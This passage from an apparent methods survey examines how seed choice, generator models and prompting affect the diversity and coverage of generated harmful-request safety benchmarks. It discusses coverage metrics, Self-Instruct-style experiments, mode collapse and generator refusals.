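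To measure coverage, the evaluator needs a reference set, which is a sample of requests that represents the target. The simplest measure is the share of reference requests with a generated item within some fixed distance, but the result depends heavily on the distance chosen. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, let the reference data set the distance. They worked with images, but the method applies to anything with an embedding:

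1. Around each of the *N* reference items, draw a ball that just reaches its *k*th nearest neighbour among the other reference items. They recommend *k* = 5.
2. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one of the *M* generated items.
3. Density is the average number of balls that each generated item falls into, divided by *k*.

Coverage shows how much of the reference the set reaches, and density shows whether the generated items resemble reference items. Suppose the reference has 100 requests for each of the ten harms, and the harms are well separated. The set about fraud and hacking can cover at most about 20% of the reference. The set with 52 requests on each harm would cover about 88% if its requests were distributed like those in the reference.

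It falls short of 100% because of chance. Naeem and colleagues proved that when the generated and reference items come from the same distribution, the expected coverage is

1 − [(*N* − 1) … (*N* − *k*)] / [(*M* + *N* − 1) … (*M* + *N* − *k*)]

This makes a large difference when the reference is much bigger than the test set. With 10,000 reference requests and *k* = 5, even perfectly representative test sets would have these scores:

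| Generated items | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 520 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 97% |

A 520-item benchmark that covers 20% of such a reference is therefore close to the highest coverage it could reach, although the 20% would look like a serious gap if quoted alone.

Density and coverage are most useful together. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, a study of image generators, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) interpret high density with low coverage as a sign that the output is concentrated in one part of the range of real images, and low values of both as a sign that it has shifted away from that range. For a seed-and-expand benchmark, the first pattern would mean that the requests are realistic but about too few subjects, and the second that they are unlike anything in the reference data.

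Density and coverage both have known faults. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) give an example with three generated items. Two score 1.5 for density, and the third, which is far from the real data, scores 0. The mean is 1, the ideal value, so the average hides the bad item. Density also becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows, according to *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024). Coverage counts a ball with one generated item the same as a ball with fifty. Salvy and colleagues propose a version of coverage that gives full credit only when a ball holds at least *k* generated items. They also rescale it so that replacing 10% of a perfect set with irrelevant items lowers the score by 10 points.

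A more serious problem for safety testing is that coverage is most likely to be overstated for rare harms, the kinds of request that a small seed set tends to leave out. A reference item with few close neighbours gets a large ball. If the reference set has only three requests about poisoning a relative, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each must be about something else, so its ball extends into other subjects. A generated request about another crime could then fall inside the ball and count as covering the poisoning request.

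In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple checks on density, coverage and five similar pairs of measures, and every measure failed many of the checks. Density reached about 200 in some cases where a perfect match would score 1. Every measure shifted with the size of the dataset, some even at around 10,000 items, and none could reliably detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no existing measure can show whether a generated set is good in absolute terms. Salvy and colleagues designed their versions of density and coverage partly in response. With the older measures, comparing two test sets of the same size against the same reference is safer than quoting a single percentage.

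### Where a reference set could come from

User logs contain requests in people's own words, but only from the users of one product. People who expect that product to refuse may disguise a request or take it elsewhere. Common requests also far outnumber rare ones, so a set could score well against the logs that Yu and colleagues used without covering self-harm at all. A public collection may overrepresent people who agreed to share their conversations.

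Incident records, such as court cases, abuse reports and databases of AI-related harm, are a more relevant reference because each one documents something that went wrong. They include only harms that someone noticed and reported, and they lag behind new methods. They usually describe the outcome rather than the request, so someone has to infer what the person might have typed. If a language model does this, the reference may have the same biases as the model-written test set, which would make the coverage score too high.

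A taxonomy, or list of harm categories, is the easiest reference to obtain. The evaluator sorts the test items into the categories and counts how many categories have at least one item, which requires no embedding. A taxonomy can include harms that no log or incident report contains yet, but only those its writers thought of. When the categories come from AI providers' usage policies, as in the benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied, full coverage means only that the set has at least one item for each category the providers had already prohibited. A single crude request also counts as covering a category as broad as "fraud".

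Image testing has the same difficulty. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a test set with few night-time pictures can make a detection model seem more reliable than it is. The paper's system labels each picture by comparing it with written descriptions such as day or night. It can then identify which of these conditions is scarce, but someone has to list the conditions first.

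Zhu and colleagues warn that collecting reference data is slow and can introduce bias. Logs, incident records and taxonomies have different biases, so evaluators could report coverage against each separately. A benchmark that covers every category of a usage policy but resembles few of the requests in a product's logs probably needs more seeds written the way users write.

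## Experiments on seeds in instruction generation

Most experiments on seeds come from work on training data, not safety tests. Instruction tuning trains a language model on thousands of tasks with answers so that it learns to do what users ask. Developers also use seed-and-expand to generate these tasks, and some have varied the seeds to see what changes. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, warn that direct comparisons between methods are scarce because each method has its own seeds, generator, prompts and filters. They also found that many methods get their diversity by starting from a large seed dataset.

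### How Self-Instruct works

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on instructions it had written itself, to teach it to follow instructions. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks to start the pool, each with one instruction and one worked example. For each prompt, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 then wrote new ones. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures shared word order, was below 0.7 against every instruction already there. The program also dropped instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", because a text-only model usually can't carry out those instructions.

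GPT-3 next wrote inputs and answers for each instruction. When it wrote the input first, it tended to favour one answer. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without errors. Wang and colleagues solved this by having GPT-3 list the possible answers first and then write an input for each. A topic list serves much the same purpose in a benchmark.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. That is about 300 instructions for every seed, compared with about ten in AdvBench.

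Wang and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence that the result was diverse. The first was a count of verb–noun pairs, in which the 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the set. This figure slightly overstates the set's variety, because the parser could extract a verb and object from only 26,559 instructions. The same 80 or so pairs made up about 28% of those.

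Self-Instruct compared every generated instruction with the 175 seeds and recorded its highest ROUGE-L score. Many instructions had little overlap with any seed, so GPT-3 was doing more than rewording the examples.

### Why distance from the seeds is not coverage

Part of this distance comes from the filter. The seeds were in the pool from the start, so the program rejected any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against one of them. No instruction in the finished set could be very close to a seed in wording, whatever GPT-3 tended to write. A difference in wording is also weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

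Even a better measure of distance from the seeds would not measure coverage, which depends on which subjects the items address. If a developer writes 50 seeds about hacking and fraud, and the generator adds 470 requests about building bombs, every new item is far from every seed, but the set has gained only one subject. If the 50 seeds already cover all ten harms the developer wants to test, new items that stay close to them would still give good coverage.

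Generated items can also keep traces of their seeds without looking much like them. Eslamloo and Roy compared their generated Java methods with the nearest real ones by counting shared five-token sequences of code. Even the closest pair shared less than half of its sequences (0.448 on a scale where 1 is identical). Yet the classifier that scored 0.83 on bugs used as seeds still scored 0.81 when they cut its training data to 2,720 pairs. Its advantage over classifiers tested on unrelated bugs therefore did not come from having more data.

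Keeping the seeds fixed and changing the generator is another way to look for their influence. In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) ran three smaller open models with the same 175 seeds, mix of six human and two generated examples, and filter as Self-Instruct. They collected 15,000 instructions from each model and compared each instruction with the most similar one in the original Self-Instruct data. The mean ROUGE-L score was about 0.62, not far below the filter's threshold for rejecting an instruction as a repeat.

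Roy and colleagues took this as a sign that small models can write good instructions. It also suggests that switching generators added less new material than a developer might hope. It is unclear how much of the overlap comes from the seeds, because short instructions share phrases such as "write a" anyway. A fair test would need a comparison set made from other seeds. The generator did make some difference. From the same seeds and the same number of instructions, LLaMA 2-7B produced 828 different verb–noun pairs and Mistral 7B produced only 467.

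### Different seeds, similar scores

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, used far fewer seeds. They took 15 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of human-written tasks, and divided them into five sets of three. They showed a model one set per prompt and asked it for a fourth example. They sampled repeatedly from these five prompts and obtained 68,478 examples, more than 4,500 per seed.

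The output covered many more kinds of task than the seeds did. Honovich and colleagues sorted 200 generated examples by hand and found 117 kinds of task. Fifteen seeds can represent at most 15 kinds, so at least 102 were new. Of the 117 kinds, 85 appeared only once, which gives a Good–Turing estimate of about 43% for the chance that the next example would be of a kind not among the 117. The count depends on how finely one sorts, and they counted some very specific tasks separately, such as identifying a recipe from its ingredients, but the result is still strong evidence against a hard limit.

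They then tested the five seed sets separately. They generated 2,000 examples from each, trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on each group, and measured how well its answers to other Super-Natural Instructions tasks matched the reference answers. The scores are averages over three training runs:

| Seeds used to generate the 2,000 examples | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Set 1 | 46.9 |
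| Set 2 | 46.1 |
| Set 3 | 46.8 |
| Set 4 | 41.9 |
| Set 5 | 46.0 |
| All five sets, 400 examples from each | 46.1 |

The scores for four of the five seed sets are within a point of each other. Changing the text around the examples in the prompt moved the score more, from 46.9 to 48.7. So on this measure the choice of seeds usually mattered little, which counts against the idea that generated data depends heavily on its seeds.

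Set 4 is the exception, with a low score. Each example had a constraints field for the permitted answers, such as "True" or "False". Two of the three seeds in set 4 had no constraints, and neither did 1,376 (69%) of the 2,000 examples generated from them. In each of the other sets, at most one of the three seeds lacked constraints, as did 1% to 44% of the generated examples. When Honovich and colleagues removed the constraints field from the whole process, the score fell to 41.7, almost the same as for set 4, so the missing constraints probably explain most of the drop.

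For a benchmark developer, the 69% matters more than the drop in score. The generator roughly reproduced a proportion from its three examples in 2,000 new ones, without being told to. If most of a developer's seeds begin "Write a tutorial on", most prompts in the finished benchmark may well begin that way too.

### A test that shares the seeds' format

The similar scores are less reassuring than they look because the seeds and the test tasks came from the same collection. All five sets shared that collection's format and style, and the test rewarded that format. A model trained on narrow data could therefore do well if the test was narrow in the same way.

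Honovich and colleagues' generated examples all kept the format of Super-Natural Instructions, and they concluded that models trained on those examples relied too much on that format. They had a language model reword the instructions more freely, and trained again with the rewordings included. The score rose from 42.0 to 50.7 on LMentry, a test of basic language skills in a different format, and from 16.0 to 28.1 on the original version of BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It fell from 51.9 to 49.3 on Super-Natural Instructions.

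The rewordings also made the training set larger, but they improved results on LMentry even when the number of examples was held equal. The tens of thousands of generated examples had therefore kept the format of the 15 seeds, and training on the narrower dataset gave the better score on the test that shared this format. A developer using only that test would have concluded that the extra variety was harmful.

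In their survey, Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the quality of training data matters most when the test resembles the training data, and that diversity matters most when it doesn't. A comparison of seed sets on familiar tasks is therefore likely to miss even large differences in diversity.

### More seeds, or more items from each

A clean test of the effect of seed numbers would change only the number of seeds and keep the generator, the prompt and the number of items fixed. The experiment in the last row of the table comes close. It used 15 seeds instead of three, with the same number of examples, 2,000. It scored 46.1, compared with an average of 45.5 for the five separate sets, so the extra seeds brought no clear gain. But each prompt still contained just three examples, all 15 seeds came from one collection, and the test could not detect wider coverage beyond that collection.

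Chen and colleagues used topics as seeds, on a much larger scale. They had GPT-4o write 10, 20 or 30 textbook-style passages on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics from Wikipedia. They trained models of two sizes on these passages together with ordinary text, and measured average accuracy on eight tests before and after instruction tuning.

With equal numbers of passages per topic, the larger topic list did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 1.2 percentage points, but it also produced about three times as much text. Chen and colleagues compensated by showing the model the smaller datasets more often, nearly eight times for the smallest. It is fairer to compare 100,000 topics at 30 passages each with 300,000 topics at 10 each, since both give three million passages. Accuracy then differed by less than half a percentage point in all four comparisons, and the shorter list was ahead in one.

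More passages per topic did not always help either. With 300,000 topics, going from 20 to 30 passages per topic lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points in all four cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, and the diversity score from their clustering method also fell. The changes are small enough that some could be due to chance.

Both topic lists are at least 2,000 times as long as AdvBench's list of seeds, so these results are weak evidence about the difference between 50 seeds and 150. But they suggest that the prompt can matter as much as the seeds. When Chen and colleagues kept the list of topics fixed but asked for different writing styles and intended readers, both diversity and accuracy improved. A safety team could vary its prompts in the same way, for example by asking the model to write requests as a teenager, a nurse or an angry former employee.

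### Several seeds in one prompt

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LinkQA*, studied how many seeds to put in a prompt and how to choose them. To generate exam-style questions, they first identified the concepts or theorems that each seed question tested, then linked two concepts whenever one question tested both. A random walk along these links picked one, two or three concepts, with a seed question for each, and the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote new questions from these concepts and seeds.

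Zhang and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version of the data. Its average score on four tests was 59.25 with one seed per prompt, 60.65 with two and 61.09 with three. Questions from the same prompt were also less alike when the prompt contained more seeds. However, prompts with two or three seeds produced more difficult questions, which could account for part of the gain. The experiment also does not show how the size of the seed pool affects the results, because the pool was enormous in every version.

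The generator tended to combine linked seeds, but when seeds were randomly paired, it stayed close to one and made less use of the rest. Zhang and colleagues measured each generated question's similarity to every seed in the prompt and took the gap between the highest and lowest values. The average gap was 0.04 for two linked seeds and 0.06 for three, compared with 0.07 and 0.11 for randomly paired seeds.

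This matters for AdvBench because each of its prompts combined five randomly chosen seeds. A request for a phishing email and a request for a bomb recipe have little in common, so the generator may have written a variation on one or the other. In that case, the prompts would provide much less variety than one would expect from 2,118,760 possible sets of five.

Putting more material into each prompt can also reduce diversity. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o several topics at once and let it choose which to combine, and the text was less diverse than with a single topic. They suspect that the free choice introduced redundancy. The contrast with LinkQA suggests that developers should choose which seeds to combine, as well as how many.

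Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting concepts. Choosing all concepts with equal probability gave an average score of 59.20, choosing them in proportion to their frequency gave 59.98, and mixing the two methods equally gave 60.96. Safety teams face a similar choice between common and rare requests, and this result is a mild argument for deliberately including both.

### Seeds of unequal value

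Some seeds lead to more new items than others. *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) started with the 175 Self-Instruct seeds and scored each one by the share of the instructions generated from it that survived the filter. For example, if prompts containing a seed produced 25 instructions and the filter kept 21, the seed scored 0.84. The program regularly replaced low-scoring seeds with generated instructions from the training batches that had changed the model most.

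A version of Llama-3-8B trained on the resulting data averaged 46.9 on four tests, compared with 46.1 for ordinary Self-Instruct. Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as 5.2%, which matches the average of the four relative gains. Most of that average comes from one test, where the score rose from 4.6 to 5.4. They also relaxed the similarity filter and changed how they grouped examples during training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the small gain came from better seeds.

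By their figures, the original Self-Instruct method had to generate about 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, and the share it discarded rose as the pool grew. With a fixed set of human seeds, each new batch contained fewer instructions that differed enough from those already in the pool. The discarded instructions add to computing costs, but developers can also track their share, at no extra cost, to notice when a seed set is producing little that is new.

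Removing seeds with low scores would be risky in a safety benchmark. Suppose only one seed concerns stalking, and the generator writes ten similarly worded requests from it. The filter would reject most of them, the seed would get a low score, and the program would remove the set's only source of stalking requests. Developers should therefore check what a seed covers before they drop it.

### What generated items leave out

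A good seed also conveys things that are hard to describe in an instruction. Eslamloo and Roy found that the faulty Java methods GPT-4o wrote without real examples typically had three statements. When the prompt included examples and a target length, the methods typically had nine, as in real code. For another kind of bug, only 36% of the pairs generated without examples were valid. They rewrote the prompt to forbid the most common mistake, but 59 of the 62 remaining invalid pairs still contained it. With real examples, 81% of pairs were valid on the first check, although a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, generated those.

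But the generated code lost some features of the seeds. Eslamloo and Roy counted 13 programming constructs in real and generated methods for each type of bug. Eleven of the 85 comparisons showed a clear difference, and in all eleven the generated code had fewer of the construct. For one type of bug involving text strings, real methods accessed an array 0.86 times on average and generated ones 0.02 times. The constructs that caused the bug showed no such drop. The lost constructs mostly belonged to the unrelated work that real code does around a bug.

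The prompt probably contributed to this, because it told the model to focus on the change between the faulty and repaired versions. A prompt for harmful requests could have a similar effect. Given a seed that contains a custody dispute and a question about how to track a former partner's phone, the model might generate versions that keep the question and drop the dispute. Real requests often include such context, which can affect whether a model refuses.

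Eslamloo and Roy conclude that kinds of code that are missing from the seeds, or that the generator reproduces badly, will remain poorly represented even in a much larger set. They recommend collecting more real seeds from neglected areas before generating more items. This is their interpretation of one corpus, and they did not test whether the gaps closed as the generated set grew.

*Unnatural Instructions* seems to suggest the opposite, with 117 kinds of task in a sample of 200. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Eslamloo and Roy told the generator to reproduce the same kind of mistake as in the example, while Honovich and colleagues only asked for another example. An open prompt lets the generator draw on everything it learned in training instead of keeping it close to the seeds, as a strict prompt does. How narrow a safety benchmark is will therefore depend on both its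 seeds and the wording of the request for new items.

### From training data to test sets

Developers generate items the same way whether they use them for training or for testing, so findings about the generated text itself should also apply to safety benchmarks. Generators can cover subjects far from those of their seeds, but they tend to keep the seeds' format and proportions. Newer models share this weakness. The 2022 experiments used versions of GPT-3, but the far more capable Claude Opus 4.7 also dropped much of the context around its examples.

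The results for exam questions and Java bugs still might not hold for harmful requests. A generator with safety training may refuse or write milder requests than the seeds, and one without it may default to the most familiar crimes. None of these experiments tested for these effects.

The scores of trained models apply much less well to benchmarks, because training can succeed with incomplete data. GPT-3 scored 6.8 on 119 unfamiliar tasks before Self-Instruct training and 39.9 afterwards, close to the 40.8 of a model that OpenAI had trained on human-written data. Yet when one author checked 200 of the Self-Instruct examples, only 54% had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct answer. GPT-3 had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so the examples mainly had to show it how to respond.

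Generalization can make up for gaps in training data, but not for gaps in a test set. A model trained without stalking requests may still learn to refuse them from examples about harassment, but an evaluator whose test set contains none learns nothing about how the model handles them. Five seed sets that train equally good models could therefore produce benchmarks with quite different gaps.

Faulty items also matter more in a test than in training data. In the sample that Wang and colleagues checked, 8% of the instructions did not describe a valid task. At the same rate, a benchmark of 520 requests would have about 42 invalid ones, which a model is unlikely to answer harmfully. If the model gave unsafe responses to 10% of valid requests, the benchmark would measure a rate of 9.2%, making the model look slightly safer than it is.

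Benchmark developers can check whether generated items inherit patterns from the seeds without training a model. They can count the subjects, opening phrases, lengths and types of user in the seeds and compare them with the same counts for the finished set. If 30 of 50 seeds concern computer crime and so do 60% of the generated items, the choice of seeds probably determined the benchmark's mix of subjects.

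## How the generating model narrows its own output

Even a broad set of seeds can produce a narrow benchmark, because generators repeat themselves. A chatbot asked for a coffee joke in five separate conversations may tell the same joke five times. This repetition is called mode collapse. Seed-and-expand is prone to it because the loop sends similar prompts to one model dozens or hundreds of times, usually each in a new conversation where the model can't see what it has already written.

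### Why preference training may cause repetition

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through preference training, in which people rate or compare answers and the preferred kinds become more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these ratings encourage repetition because people tend to like familiar text. When two answers are equally good, raters lean towards the more typical one.

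They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from an existing set of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. The researchers modelled the helpfulness rating as

rating = true quality + *α* × log(*p*)

where *p* is the probability of the answer under a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text. With no bias towards typical answers, *α* would be zero. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

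Preference training also includes a penalty, with weight *β*, for moving too far from the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probability for each is then proportional to

*p*^*γ*, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Whenever *α* is positive, *γ* is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a base model would write five kinds of harmful request with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%. If *γ* is 2, these become about 69%, 25%, 6%, 0.4% and 0.03%. The chance that 520 independent items include none of the rarest kind rises from 0.5% to 87%.

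Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, instead blame the penalty, which they say leads models to give majority opinions too much weight. Both causes could operate at once, and either way, the training that follows text prediction seems to cause much of the loss of variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring some of a chatbot's layers to their earlier state brought back variety while its answers stayed accurate. But mode collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the target data on some datasets.

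### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot users, sampling 50 answers per query from each model with settings that allow plenty of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to a query was above 0.8. Average similarities between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies. A developer who pools the output of several generators may therefore gain less variety than expected.

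A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different queries, scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a guide to the scale, since any two answers to the same query share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the same data by pairing answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers still show some repetition, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

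Schaeffer and colleagues also directly counted the ideas in 2,150 answers to a request for a metaphor involving time. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, and the next most common comparison appeared in only 4.5%. The answers contained 144 different comparisons in total, or 78 without one model that replied with long lists. Models can therefore produce other comparisons, but a developer who collects a few hundred answers will mostly get rivers. If phishing emails are as dominant among generated fraud requests, they will crowd out investment scams and fake charities.

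People might favour the river too, and neither study includes human answers to the same prompts. Some evidence from other tasks suggests that people vary more. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and model answers to the same questions and instructions. On a scale based on self-BLEU, where 100 means no shared phrasing, the human answers scored 89 and the model answers 80. The model answers were about three times as long, which may explain part of the gap, and the difference in meaning was small. *CogGym* (2026) used rating scales instead of free text, and found that repeated runs of a model gave markedly less varied ratings than a group of people did.

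### One prompt, two hundred times

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the effect of repeating one prompt many times. They asked GPT-5-mini for 1,000 sustainable packaging ideas in 200 separate batches of five. The prompt contained no hand-written examples, so any repetition came from the model and the fixed wording of the request.

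One measure of this narrowing is the collapse rate, the share of ideas in the last 50 batches that have a cosine similarity above 0.85 to an idea from the first 50. Plain prompting averaged 5.6% over three runs. In single runs on other subjects, the rate was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science. A narrow category of harm, such as card fraud, may have a rate closer to that of the exam questions, because there are fewer distinct things to ask about it.

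Dynamic Context Evolution adds three steps to plain prompting:

1. The model estimates how likely another model would be to suggest each idea, and the program discards any idea with an estimate of 10% or more.
2. The program stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ideas with a similarity above 0.85 to a stored one.
3. The program rewrites the prompt for each batch. It lists recent ideas and overused themes to avoid, names neglected categories, and rotates through four strategies, such as imposing an extreme constraint.

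The collapse rate had to fall to 0%, because the second step removes exactly the near-duplicates that the collapse rate counts, using the same embedding and threshold. Lingo and Chhajer therefore repeated the measurement with a second embedding model, MiniLM. The rate was still 0% for the managed method, but it was now only 0.8% for plain prompting. The filter evidently works, but the size of the problem it solves depends heavily on the embedding.

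They also used MiniLM to count clusters of similar ideas after 200 batches, with at least five ideas in each cluster:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 2 | 14 | 17 | 11.0 |
| Dynamic Context Evolution | 18 | 18 | 17 | 17.7 |

Plain prompting did nearly as well as the managed method in one run and very badly in another. A developer who generates a benchmark only once can't tell which kind of run it was. The averages are weaker evidence because they depend on the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of three ideas, plain prompting averaged 32.7 clusters and the managed method 19.7. Lingo and Chhajer think the smaller minimum splits repetitive output into many fragments. That is plausible, but because changing this one setting reverses the ranking, the averages can't establish which method has broader coverage.

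Their tests of the separate steps are more useful for benchmark developers, although each count below comes from a single run. Removing near-duplicates without changing the prompts gave nine clusters, changing the prompts without removing duplicates gave 17, and doing both gave 19. A duplicate filter, which many benchmark pipelines already have, can only select from the ideas the generator produces, while rewritten prompts can direct the generator to other subjects.

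The first step would need care in a safety benchmark, because the 10% rule could throw out the ordinary harmful requests that real users are most likely to send. Of 1,000 ideas from plain prompting, 852 were too obvious by this rule, and 826 of those were not near-duplicates of anything earlier.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Developers who use a commercial model usually can't change its training, so they need remedies that work through the prompt. One simple remedy is verbalized sampling, in which the developer asks for several answers and the probability of each. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke will typically give the most typical joke, but if it is asked for a distribution of jokes, its typical reply is a varied list. *BehaviorBench* (2026) gives some support for this, since models often described the spread of human behaviour more accurately than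 they reproduced it through repeated sampling.

*Verbalized Sampling* compares three kinds of prompt, with the same total number of answers for each. The scores are average distances between embeddings, multiplied by 100:

| Task | One answer per prompt | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

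Verbalized sampling raises diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one response at a time. Asking for a plain list without probabilities achieves 59% to 89% of that gain. AdvBench was already generated by asking for ten requests at a time, so adding probabilities would probably have helped only modestly.

Other researchers have had mixed results with verbalized sampling. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or worse. When GPT-4o gave as many as 100 answers to simple questions, the plain list covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, covered 87.2%. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling lowered quality on two newer models. Compared with direct prompting, the score from a judging model fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano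 and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4.

Two studies applied verbalized sampling to test material. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to write test scenarios for computer-use agents, models that operate a computer for a user. Each scenario pairs a slightly reworded harmless task with a harm the agent might cause while doing it. They chose the method for variety and scale, but they also guided the model with templates of common harms, which influence the harms the scenarios cover.

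*Lost in the Request* (2026) used a model to rewrite requests to email agents in different styles. When asked for one rewrite at a time, the model reused the same stock opening for item after item. The revised method requested six candidates at once, assigned each a different framing from a prepared menu, and favoured the candidate whose opening words had been used least. The menu is a second set of hand-written seeds, for style instead of subject.

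In *Gap Detection*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for missing ideas more directly. Their program looks for points in the embedding space that are close to the query but far from every existing answer, and a model then turns these points into text. On 90 queries, average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.69, though they did not repeat the runs to check for chance variation. A safety team could replace the query with descriptions of harms, but the search would then miss any harm the team's list leaves out.

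### Topics that generators refuse or soften

A generating model may refuse to write harmful test items, though it rarely refuses requests for jokes or packaging ideas. If it refuses some topics more than others, the finished set will have gaps that no choice of seeds would remove.

Measurements of how often models refuse to write test requests are hard to find, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measures how often they refuse to answer such requests. Models declined about 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of requests for specialized advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate ranged from 17% for defamation to 92% for violent crimes. If a generator refused to write requests at Gemini's rates, 100 attempts on each topic would yield 83 requests about defamation and 8 about violent crimes. A developer who kept prompting until the set reached 520 items might never notice this imbalance.

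The actual rates for writing these requests are probably lower, because a developer can explain what the requests are for. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests to extend the 100 pairs in JailbreakBench, including requests about weapons and malicious software. The prompt described the model as a safety researcher building a benchmark. It also restricted the requests to direct commands of 12 to 14 words, so the new items have a uniform format whatever their subject.

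*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) used GPT-4 and Gemini to write requests that would plausibly trigger a refusal, giving them examples in several categories and mixing their outputs to increase variety. But even a model that follows this instruction will tend to write requests that it recognises as forbidden. The method is therefore likely to leave out dangerous requests that models mistake for innocent ones, which are among the most important to test.

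Softening is harder to spot than refusal because the item still appears in the set. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where a model made toxic text less severe while rewriting it to target a different group. This could raise or lower a benchmark score, because models are more likely to answer a milder request, but the answer contains less for a scorer to mark as harmful.

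An uncensored generator, such as the one behind AdvBench, rarely refuses. Such models are often smaller or older than the leading chatbots, so they may have learned less about unusual crimes and return to familiar ones. This worry is reasonable, but it seems to rest on general impressions of these models and not on measurements of the requests they write. AdvBench can't settle the question because its requests came from only one generator. It also has no formal categories, as *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) points out, so it has no targets that would reveal a shortage. A developer who sets a quota for each topic and records every refusal would at least know where the generator fell short.

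### Separating the seeds from the generator

To find out how much of a benchmark's narrowness comes from its seeds, a researcher could cross seed sets with generators: use every seed set with every generator, keep the prompt, filter and number of items the same, and measure each result's coverage of one reference set. Here is an imaginary outcome with two of each:

| Coverage of the reference set | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
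|---|---|---|
| Narrow seeds | 30% | 34% |
| Broad seeds | 50% | 70% |

On average, broad seeds add 28 percentage points and the second generator adds 12, but the generator's effect depends on the seeds. Changing the generator adds 20 points with broad seeds and only 4 with narrow ones, so a team with narrow seeds would gain little from a better model. Each combination also needs several runs, since plain prompting in Lingo and Chhajer's experiment produced anywhere from 2 to 17 clusters with the same prompt and model.

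The crossing does not reveal gaps that both generators share. If both neglect eating disorders, their results will not differ on that subject, and the comparison will attribute none of the gap to the generators. The findings on similarity between models make this a realistic possibility. A further set of the same size, written by people from the same seeds, would help to expose such gaps.

Three studies have carried out parts of this design, but none crosses seed sets with generators, and none concerns harmful requests. Honovich and colleagues changed the seeds and kept the generator, while Roy and colleagues kept the Self-Instruct seeds and changed the generator. Schaffelder and Gatt kept the prompts fixed and trained models on answers from either one generator or four. They used perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict, to measure how far the trained models'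 output had narrowed. For their smaller model, average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one generator's answers, 1.38 after training on four generators' answers and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using four generators instead of one closed less than a tenth of the gap with human answers.

Generating the items for a small version of the full experiment would cost about $3, at the roughly $0.50 per 1,000 ideas that Lingo and Chhajer paid. Two seed sets, two generators and three runs of each combination make 12 sets of 520 items, or 6,240 in total. Nearly all the money would go to building a good reference set and paying people to write the comparison items.

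## Audits of published harmful-request benchmarks

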